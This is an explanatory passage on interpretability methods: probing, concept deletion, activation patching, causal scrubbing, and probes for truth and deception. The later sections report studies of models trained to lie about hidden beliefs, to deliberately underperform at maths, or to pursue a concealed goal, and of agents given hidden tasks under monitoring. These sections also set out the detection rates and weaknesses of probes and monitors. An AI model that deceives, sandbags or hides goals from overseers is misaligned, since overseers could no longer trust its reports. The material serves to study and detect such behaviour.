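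Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, and were only modestly more accurate on the trained network than on an untrained one. Nonlinear probes did very well on the trained network, but only slightly better than linear probes on the untrained one. The probes' own computation therefore can't fully explain their accuracy on the trained network. Li and colleagues inferred that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

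In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of "black" or "white". With these labels, a linear probe could read the board almost perfectly. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer.

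| Probe and labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty, untrained network | 26.7% | – |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty, untrained network | 25.4% | – |
| Linear, black/white/empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | – | 0.4% |

The difference again comes from "exclusive or". A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. "Mine or yours" and whose turn it is together determine the colour, but a weighted sum of the two can't compute it. A linear probe should therefore recognise the empty squares and do little better than guess the colour of the rest. About half the squares are empty on average, so it should be wrong about 25% of the time, which is what Nanda and colleagues measured.

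The original results were correct, but they supported a narrower conclusion than the one Li and colleagues drew. A failed linear probe shows only that the network does not linearly encode the labels the researcher chose. Black and white are the obvious labels to someone watching a game, but a network that predicts moves for both players can treat every turn alike if it labels the pieces "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues call the danger "projecting our preconceptions" and point out that whether an encoding is linear also depends on the label. If a unit's activation were the square of a distance, it would encode the distance nonlinearly and the squared distance linearly.

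Other work has repeated the main result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same advantage for relative labels and finds that a linear probe works even on a single-layer transformer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen, on Othello. Yuan and Søgaard recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy using a method that needs no labelled boards. Testing whether a network uses the board that a probe decodes requires interventions.

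### Why linear probes work so often

A deep nonlinear network need not store information in a form that a linear probe can read. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the design of transformers encourages it. Both the attention heads and the final step that produces the logits multiply activations by matrices. If one of these steps reads a feature from the activation vector h as a weighted sum w·h, with the same w in every context, then only the part of h that lies along w can affect the result. The feature therefore has to appear along that direction in every sentence that expresses it, where a linear probe can find it.

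The theorem assumes that the network reads the feature linearly, so it doesn't show that every feature is linear. MLPs can also extract information nonlinearly, and a linear probe can miss that information. Saurez and colleagues demonstrated this themselves by training a small transformer on modular division, where the answer is one of 97 numbers, with a nonlinear output layer in place of the usual matrix. The network was about 95% accurate on new problems, but a linear probe on the activations that fed the output layer was only about 20% accurate. In some other runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded.

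### Predicting activations from features

Accuracy is also a poor measure of how much of a layer's activity a property accounts for. In Shen and colleagues' study of wav2vec2, a model that processes recorded speech, a probe could identify the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. These figures are not comparable because the tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of possible answers.

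Their *encoding probe* works in the opposite direction, using linear regression to predict the activations from features such as the speaker, the speech sounds and the grammar. They then remove one feature, refit the regression, and measure how much more of the variation in the activations goes unexplained. For wav2vec2, removing the speech sounds left more variation unexplained than removing the speaker did, the opposite of what the accuracies might suggest. In the top layers of a version trained further to recognise speakers, an ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds better than chance, but removing them from the regression made almost no difference to how much variation it explained.

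The encoding probe can also separate properties that usually go together. Many words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a probe for grammar may be detecting words instead. Without the grammatical features, the regression explained less of the variation in BERT's activations, even though it still had information about the words. The activations therefore carry some grammar beyond what those word features capture. The size of each contribution depends on which features researchers include and how they represent them, and Shen and colleagues advise caution in ranking features.

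A feature can contribute a lot to the activations without contributing much to the output. In the example network, two features, "x1 and x2" and x3, together predict both hidden units exactly. Without x3, 84% of the variation in the hidden layer is unexplained, because h2 varies much more than h1. By this measure, x3 is by far the most important feature in the layer, but it doesn't affect the output because the network multiplies it by zero.

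## The gap between information a model holds and information it uses

In the example network, a probe can read x3 perfectly from h2, yet changing h2 never affects the output. Probes are less accurate on x1, which does affect the output. A probe's accuracy therefore can't establish whether the network uses the information the probe finds.

This can also happen when weights are learned rather than hand-picked, because training doesn't always remove information a network doesn't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the three answers. A probe for tense was still 82.8% accurate on one network trained on this data, compared with 82.9% on a network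 trained on the same number of ordinary sentence pairs and 50% for guessing. The results were similar for whether a sentence's subject or object was singular or plural.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word embeddings, which were pretrained on other text. With random initial embeddings, the tense probe's accuracy was only about 63%, but it was again nearly the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

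Ravichander and colleagues also made an artificial task with strings of letters, where the answer depended only on each string's first letter. They inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could identify the strings containing a "c" well above chance, although the letter was irrelevant to the task. Networks with fewer units kept less of this information.

Decodability and sensitivity can also diverge during training. In the language models that Wang and colleagues studied, probe scores usually kept rising, while the share of the loss's sensitivity along the probes' directions often peaked early and then fell.

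### Deleting a property

A more direct way to test for use is to delete a property from the activations and see whether the output gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, start by training a linear probe for the property. Suppose the probe depends on a single direction w, scaled to length 1. They remove the part of each activation vector h that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w·h)w

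The probe now gives every input the same score. Other directions may still carry the property, so researchers train a new probe on h′, remove its direction too, and repeat until a new probe does barely better than always guessing the most common label. Then they run the rest of the network on the remaining representation.

In the example network, a probe for x3 trained on all eight rows picks out the h2 direction. Removing that direction sets h2 to zero but changes no output, so the test correctly shows that the network does not use x3.

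Damaging a network's activations in almost any way can hurt its output. Elazar and colleagues therefore remove the same number of random directions as a control, and count a property as used only if deleting it does more harm. They applied the method to BERT's last layer and measured how well the model predicted each word of a sentence. The intact model was about 94% accurate because its input included the word it was predicting.

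| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
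| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes found phrase boundaries quite well, but deleting the boundary information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not significantly predict how much a deletion hurt performance.

Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT uses parts of speech, named entities and grammatical links to predict words. The evidence for grammatical links is much weaker than the rest. Deleting them meant removing 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's activation vectors, and removing any 738 directions destroys nearly all the information there. When the researchers hid the word from BERT, it predicted the word with 4.7% accuracy whether they deleted grammatical links or random directions, which by their own rule is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical links.

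The evidence that the model uses parts of speech was stronger in that version of the test. Deleting information about the 12 classes cut accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while random deletion cut it only to 54.6%. Accuracy fell most on small grammatical words. On determiners such as "the", it fell from 82.3% to 16.6%, compared with a fall from 46.7% to 35.0% on verbs.

A deletion that does no harm shows only that the later layers don't need the property in the form the method removed. BERT may have finished using phrase boundaries before the last layer, since deleting them from some middle layers hurt its predictions of hidden words. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers can sometimes rebuild what was removed. After Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information from any one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers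 were only about 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual.

### Deleting too much, or too little

The method can also wrongly indicate that a network uses a property. Suppose we train the probe for x3 only on the four rows of the example network in which x3 equals "x1 and x2". The hidden activations (h1, h2) are (0, 0) in three of these rows and (0.5, 1) in the fourth. The probe that separates these two points by the widest margin uses the direction (0.5, 1), which combines h1 and h2.

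Removing this direction turns (0.5, 1) into (0, 0), so the output at (1, 1, 1) falls from 1 to 0 and the network appears to use x3. The altered network does depend on x3, since its output is 0.8 at (1, 1, 0) and 0 at (1, 1, 1), but the deletion created the dependence it was meant to test for.

The random control would not reveal the mistake, because removing a random direction lowers the output at (1, 1, 1) by only 0.5 on average. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues give the network the property's true labels and retrain its final step to see whether its accuracy recovers. This would not reveal the mistake either, because x3 is the right answer in these four rows, so supplying it would repair any damage.

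Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even when the property's own features are enough to predict it perfectly, as h2 is here. If the main-task features also predict the property in the cases closest to the probe's boundary, a maximum-margin probe will give those features some weight, and the deletion will damage them.

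They tested this on classifiers that they had trained not to use the property. One classifier detected number words in sentences, and the property to delete was sentence length. After repeated deletion, the classifier eventually did no better than guessing. Stopping earlier did not solve the problem. In one run, by the time accuracy began to fall, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25%, more than it had before any deletion. Classifiers for three real datasets also lost most or all of their ability to do their task when the property and the task were correlated. Amnesic probing would have led to the wrong conclusion that these classifiers used the property.

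Adversarial removal instead trains a network to do its task while preventing a probe from detecting the property. Kumar and colleagues found that it left much of the property in place, and on two Twitter datasets the resulting classifiers relied on the property about as much as ordinary ones. They also briefly mention methods that calculate a suitable projection directly instead of training one probe after another.

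Even a more exact deletion would not solve the problem of correlated data. In the four rows above, any method that leaves no linear trace of x3 has to move (0, 0) and (0.5, 1) to the same point, which also erases "x1 and x2". Better data would help more, since with all eight rows the probe uses h2 alone. For text, Kumar and colleagues suggest writing pairs of examples that differ only in the property, though this is hard for many properties.

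### Features that move the probe and features that move the model

A probe's direction combines many features of a model's activations, and some may matter much more to the output than others. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for whether a statement is true. They gave Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and an instruction to answer deceptively, and it replied "True" or "False". They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations at layer 20 into 16,384 features.

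Tiwari and colleagues ranked these features in two ways. The first was by how closely each feature's direction d aligned with the probe's direction w, measured by the size of w·d. The second was by how sensitive the gap between the logits of "True" and "False" was to the feature's activation, measured with gradients. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common. Two random rankings would share fewer than one on average, so these rankings are related, but only weakly.

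They then subtracted chosen features from the activations and counted how often the answer flipped. Subtracting features near the top of both rankings flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. Subtracting the probe-only features changed the probe's score more than subtracting the shared features did, even though it flipped fewer answers.

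The 27% comes from removing 54 shared features, and removing 16 flipped only 13%. The gap was also smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. There, sets of 28 features flipped 12.2% of answers if shared and 8.5% if probe-only. These averages from five further runs compare sets of equal size:

| Removed from the activations | Answers flipped |
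|---|---|
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's score, counting how strongly they activate | 17.6% |
| 16 shared features | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the information the probe decoded did affect the model's behaviour here. The paper's title suggests a broader conclusion than the results support. The problem was selecting features by alignment alone, since a feature can align perfectly with the probe's direction but rarely activate. The method in the first row of the table also uses the probe, but it accounts for activation and does nearly three times as well as alignment alone.

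The flips did not make the model more honest. In one test of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and the share of correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. The experiment covers one model and one layer, so the size of the gap may well differ in other models or layers.

### When an intervention misleads

Researchers can test whether a model uses some information by changing its activations and observing the effect on its output. This test is not conclusive, because the intervention can change the output by a route that the model does not normally use.

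The example network shows how. Take the inputs (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), which differ only in x3. Their hidden activations are (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1), and both outputs are 1. Now run the second input, but replace the part of its activation along one direction v with the corresponding part from the first. This is *activation patching* restricted to a direction, and if v has length 1 the result is

h_patched = h + (v·h_source − v·h)v

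With v = (1, 1)/√2, the patched activation is (0, 0.5) and the output drops from 1 to 0. If we instead copy both hidden units from the first input, the output stays at 1, as it should. The drop therefore doesn't show that we have found where the network uses x3.

The direction v combines h1, which affects the output but is the same for both inputs, with h2, which differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output. Because h2 differs, patching along v changes h1 to a new value.

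*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion and reports a case in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence that introduces Mary and John and breaks off as John gives something to someone, the model should answer "Mary". Earlier research had found that certain attention heads pass on information about which name came first, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless searched that MLP for a direction carrying the order of the names. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as desired.

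A patch's effect is the percentage by which it reduced the difference between the model's logits for the right and wrong names. Above 100%, the patched model gives the wrong name the higher logit on average.

| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
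| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of a direction is the part that does not affect the next step. For the MLP, this is the part that the output weights map to zero, and for the residual stream, it is the part that the heads known to copy the name do not read. Removing this part eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual stream direction passed both checks, so DAS can also find genuine directions.

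Makelov and colleagues expect the illusion to be common. GPT-2's MLPs turn 3,072 activations into 768 outputs, which leaves at least 2,304 dimensions with no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues found directions that worked even better after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers.

### The reply

DAS's developers, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, arguing that these directions simply reflect how networks represent information. Activations naturally vary in ways that don't affect the next step, so a good direction will often have a disconnected part.

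Their main example is a toy network from the original paper. It copies a number x into the first and third of its three hidden units and leaves the second at zero. The units' output weights are 0, 2 and 1, so the output is x, carried by the third unit. When Wu and colleagues remove the disconnected part of the third unit's direction, only 20% of the patch's effect remains, so by this test the genuine direction counts as an illusion.

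The 20% arises because they don't rescale the remaining part to length 1. Patching along a direction requires this rescaling, and with it the full effect survives. The full effect also survives for the toy network's illusory direction, so the test can't tell the two apart. Wu and colleagues are right that the test is unreliable here, though for a somewhat different reason. Makelov and colleagues say the distinction between illusory and genuine directions is artificial in the toy network, because rotating its hidden layer makes the illusory direction the genuine one. They think the distinction is meaningful in a real transformer, where heads and MLPs are separate parts that do different work.

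Wu and colleagues also call the GPT-2 evidence weak. Patching the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a null result. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so a single component that removes nearly half of the preference is important. Their argument seems reasonable. Even if it is wrong, the result needs explaining, because patching the whole layer removes none of the preference.

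One possible explanation is that the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they think it unlikely because it would require nearly exact cancellation in a great many layers, and because random weights produce such directions too.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if we split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts cancel some or all of its effect. In the example network, patching along (1, 1)/√2 changes the output by −1, patching along the perpendicular direction (1, −1)/√2 changes it by +1, and patching both units changes it by 0.

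The usual form of DAS rewards larger effects, so it tends to find such parts. On movie reviews, one learned direction just before the output of a small Qwen model moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input instead of exceeding it, and most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. They recommend always reporting the effect of patching the whole activation alongside the result. By that standard, even the residual stream direction in GPT-2 has a slightly inflated effect, 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole activation.

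### Combining a probe with an intervention

Some researchers avoid these problems by claiming less. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) probes language models for their next move in a grid world, and states that it uses accuracy only as a measure of decodability. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out what each kind of evidence supports, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as its example. A probe can show that refusal is decodable from a layer, and an intervention can show that changing the layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. Neither shows that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new kinds of prompt.

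A probe and an intervention are more convincing together than alone, because the probe tests whether the activations carry information about a property and the intervention tests whether the output depends on that information. The evidence is strongest when the property varies independently of others in the data, when changing it in the activations shifts the output in the predicted direction, and when that shift is no larger than the shift from patching the whole activation. It is then reasonable to conclude that the model uses this information at that layer on similar inputs.

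The example network meets this standard for the property "x1 and x2". A probe on h1 predicts the property perfectly. Copying h1 from (1, 1, 0) into a run on (1, 0, 0) raises the output from 0 to 1, as copying the whole hidden layer does. But these results don't show how the network computes h1. A unit that multiplied x1 by x2 and halved the result would have the same activation in all eight rows and give the same results in both tests.

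## Probes for truth and deception

Researchers have built probes meant to detect whether a language model takes a statement to be true, or whether it is lying. Saying that such a probe works can mean at least three things. The weakest claim is that it predicts the labels "true" and "false" on test examples that resemble its training data. A stronger claim is that it tracks truth, so it also works on new kinds of statement. The strongest is that it detects what the model believes, which may be wrong. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a truth probe should mark that statement false, but a belief probe should mark it true.

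### Searching for truth without labels

An ordinary probe needs labels, which people can't supply for questions they can't answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels or the model's own answers. It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a question.

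For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", CCS makes one text that answers "Yes" (x⁺) and another that answers "No" (x⁻), and records the model's activations on both. It subtracts the average activation for each answer, so that the probe can't simply detect the word "Yes". It then trains a linear probe that gives each text a probability p of being true. The loss for one question is

loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

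The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

The CCS loss doesn't determine which of the two groups of answers is the true one. Burns and colleagues used whichever labeling was more accurate on the test data, so CCS could not score below 50%.

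CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers averaged 67.2%, after an adjustment that made both answers equally common, and a probe trained with labels averaged 83.7%. CCS probes trained on one dataset often worked about as well on another, which is some evidence that they tracked more than the quirks of their training data.

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS therefore seems to have recovered some correct answers that the model did not output. The drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than the false answers, because correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models. Burns and colleagues did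 not test CCS on models that were actively lying.

### Other features with the same structure

CCS assumes that few features besides truth give its probe a low loss. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can give a loss of zero. For example, let h be 1 if a question has an even number of words and 0 otherwise. A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has zero loss because the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0.

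The theorem doesn't prove that training will find such a probe. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The CCS probes then classified the reviews no better than chance, and many identified the added word with 100% accuracy. When the prompt included "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

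In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except about companies, where she answered wrongly because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

CCS also tended to agree with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which activations vary most, without using consistency. In the example network, PCA on the hidden layer would pick out h2, the unit that has no effect on the output.

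A probe trained with labels still worked well in these experiments, so the activations contained the right answer, but CCS failed to single it out. The experiments with Alice point to a more realistic problem than those that added "Banana" to the data. Farquhar and colleagues expect capable models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, and those beliefs can be just as consistent as the model's own. They acknowledge that their probes may not have found such a representation, since a probe could predict Alice's opinion by checking whether two words in the prompt match.

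### Statements with "not"

A truth probe trained on labelled statements can still fail on negated ones. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt an earlier probe of this kind on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. After training on other topics, the probe classified scientific statements with 82.6% accuracy. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 40.8%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 52.6%.

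Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS probes on pairs of statements and their negations, and the probes scored between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, they gave statements without a negation an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035. The probes had mostly learned to detect negation, even though the researchers had subtracted each group's average activation, as Burns and colleagues did.

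Levinstein and Herrmann also doubt that better data would fully solve the problem. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is clear, and among those, "true" nearly coincides with "true and commonly believed" and "true and easy to verify online". A probe that tracks any of these properties would do well on the test set.

Even a probe that tracked truth perfectly might not measure what the model believes. Suppose an investor's uncle always gives wrong stock tips. The investor can make excellent forecasts by reversing the tips, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or use them when buying stocks. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a probe's output, likewise, counts as the model's belief only if the model uses the information in the right way.

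### Moving a model's judgment

Marks and Tegmark (2023) answered part of this criticism in *The Geometry of Truth* with better training data. They built datasets of simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, many with negated or reversed versions. For example, "Beijing is in China" is true, but it also contains two closely associated names. Adding "not" makes the statement false without removing the association, so a probe trained on both versions can't rely on the association.

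Training on statements together with their opposites made probes generalise better. In the LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on number comparisons were over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish words. The probes also detected more than how likely the text was. The larger model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. A probe trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets of statements like this.

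Marks and Tegmark then intervened. They took a direction θ from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones, and added it to the activations at the end of a false statement. The model then had to label the statement "TRUE" or "FALSE". If D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", the effect is

effect = (D after adding θ − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

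An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. Subtracting θ from true statements tests the reverse. The table gives results for statements about Spanish words. The first three directions come from statements about cities and the negations of those statements.

| Direction | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
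|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary linear probe | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Difference of averages, likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The first three directions classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but their effects on the smaller model differed greatly. The last row is hard to reconcile with the view that the interventions isolate truth, because that direction comes from text that makes no factual claims. Truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so these statements are poorly suited to separating the two. The results do show that the directions affect how the model labels statements, which Burns and colleagues had not shown. Marks and Tegmark concede that they can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

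Training a model only to predict text could also plausibly lead it to represent truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, point out that if true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, telling them apart helps to predict what comes next. A one-layer transformer they trained on such data first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false linearly.

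### From falsehood to deception

A false statement may be an honest mistake, so a deception detector needs different training data from a truth probe. For *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using paired honest and dishonest prompts. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes their tests, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. An ordinary linear probe did best in these tests.

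They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found an error in the released code that sets the probe's threshold. With the error corrected, the probe caught 73.2%.

When deception is rare, most of a probe's alarms can be false even at a false-positive rate of 1%. Suppose that 1,000 of a million responses are deceptive. The corrected probe would catch 732 of them and wrongly flag 9,990 honest responses, so only about 7% of the responses it flagged would be deceptive.

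Deception takes several forms. Berger's *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (2026) found that some models can reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false. Probes for falsehood are not designed to catch such statements. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that matching probes to types of deception could improve detection much more than choosing the best single probe.

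### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When a prompt told the models to lie, the detectors generally worked better on more capable models. The researchers then fine-tuned models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female, and to deny it when asked.

It is hard to be sure that a model trained to say something false is lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might produce the words automatically. Cooney and colleagues therefore checked that their 13 models acted on their hidden beliefs in other contexts. For example, one model used feminine endings when it translated the user's words into French, as it would if it believed the user was a woman.

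The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers. Guessing scores 0.5. For prompted lies, two probes and a detector based on the model's answers to unrelated questions had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. For trained lies, the Apollo probe scored 0.52, the unrelated-questions detector 0.50, and the researchers' own probe 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but this comparison favours it because the researchers had used the same kind of reasoning to verify the beliefs.

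*Did you lie?* also reports that the researchers' own probe still worked well when a prompt produced the gender-related lies and failed only when the lies came from training. A probe's success on prompted lies is therefore weak evidence that it will detect lies a model learns in training.

### Larger probes on newer models

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results with more data and more powerful probes. Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts, and some of their probes combine activations from many tokens and six layers. The researchers count a model as believing a statement if the conversation clearly supports it, if the model asserts it once it is no longer under pressure to deny it, or if the model must have learned it in training. Most of the training examples are of the first kind, where a model contradicts something earlier in the conversation.

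One test gave AI agents a normal task and, in some runs, a hidden one as well. The researchers measured each detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen bad step higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models monitoring the agents' actions. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe on the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 caught 25 to 28 percentage points more bad steps than a monitor using the language model Kimi K3.

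These monitors had no access to the agents' system prompts or reasoning, while an agent's activations can reflect everything it has read, including the instruction to pursue the hidden task. An agent that developed a bad goal without instructions might be harder to catch. The researchers also set the thresholds for these detection rates on the test data, whereas a real monitor would need a threshold in advance.

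Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested eight models that deny a hidden goal, seven of them from the study by Cooney and colleagues. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for one that deliberately does badly at maths. This is a large improvement, although high scores are easier to get on AUROC than on balanced accuracy because AUROC needs no threshold. But comparing the model's probabilities of admitting and denying a lie worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

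The eighth model promotes a fictional cloud provider to business customers but behaves normally with free users. When the model denied having this goal, the probe detected 94% of the denials to business customers, at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free users, but the probe may also have missed the lie. Researchers who attribute a probe's failures to the absence of a belief need evidence of that absence that doesn't come from the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues offer some for the maths model, where the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour.

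### Detecting and explaining

A detector has to predict reliably under the conditions in which people will use it, but it doesn't have to find a cause. A barometer is useful for predicting storms even though it doesn't produce them. Similarly, a probe that detects a side effect of lying could be useful as long as the side effect keeps accompanying lies.

*AgentDecept* (2026) shows that a probe can detect deception without direct access to the deceiver's beliefs. The study ran transcripts of Gemini agents through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations rather than Gemini's. A probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. But the high AUROC did not guarantee a good detector. The probe caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification at a false-positive rate of 2%, and only 18.9% at 1%.

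To claim that a model denied a goal because it represented admitting the goal as risky, researchers would have to change that representation and show that the denial changes as predicted. Accurate detection of the denials can't establish this causal link. A direction can also have a large effect on a model's outputs and still be a poor detector. Marks and Tegmark's direction for likely text strongly changed which statements the smaller LLaMA-2 model called true, but it was worse than chance at recognising true statements in some of their datasets.

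## How causal scrubbing tests a claimed mechanism

A claim about a network's mechanism usually has several parts. For example, the claim might be that one unit checks the first input, another checks the second, and a third combines the results. The interventions described so far change one activation, direction or set of features and measure the effect. Causal scrubbing tests all the parts of a claim together and gives the result as a single number.

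Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the method in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). At the time, researchers tested each proposed mechanism in whatever way seemed suitable, so judging a result required a deep understanding of both the explanation and the behaviour. The team wanted a test closer to the automatic ones that programmers run on software. Their method starts from the idea that an explanation implies that certain activations are interchangeable. If a unit's only role is to record whether a sentence is a question, its activation on one question should work as well as its activation on another. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the explanation allows in the same run and measures how much worse the network performs.

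### Stating the hypothesis

A hypothesis consists of three things, (G, I, c).

G is the model's computational graph. Each node does part of the computation, and the arrows show where each node's output goes. G must give the same output as the model on every input in the dataset. It usually includes the correct label and the loss, so that its last node gives the model's error.

I is the interpretation graph. Its nodes compute things a person can understand, such as "x1 and x2".

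The correspondence c pairs each node of I with a different node of G. If an arrow joins two nodes of I, an arrow must also join their partners in G. Under the hypothesis, any node of G without a partner is unimportant for the behaviour.

For the example network, the interpretation graph I might have one node between the input and the output, "x1 and x2", which the mapping c pairs with h1. The other hidden unit, h2, isn't paired with any node in I, so it counts as unimportant.

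The correspondence does not include a formula for converting values in one graph to values in the other. For example, this hypothesis does not specify that h1 should be 0.5 when both inputs are 1. The test therefore checks only whether inputs that agree on "x1 and x2" are interchangeable at h1.

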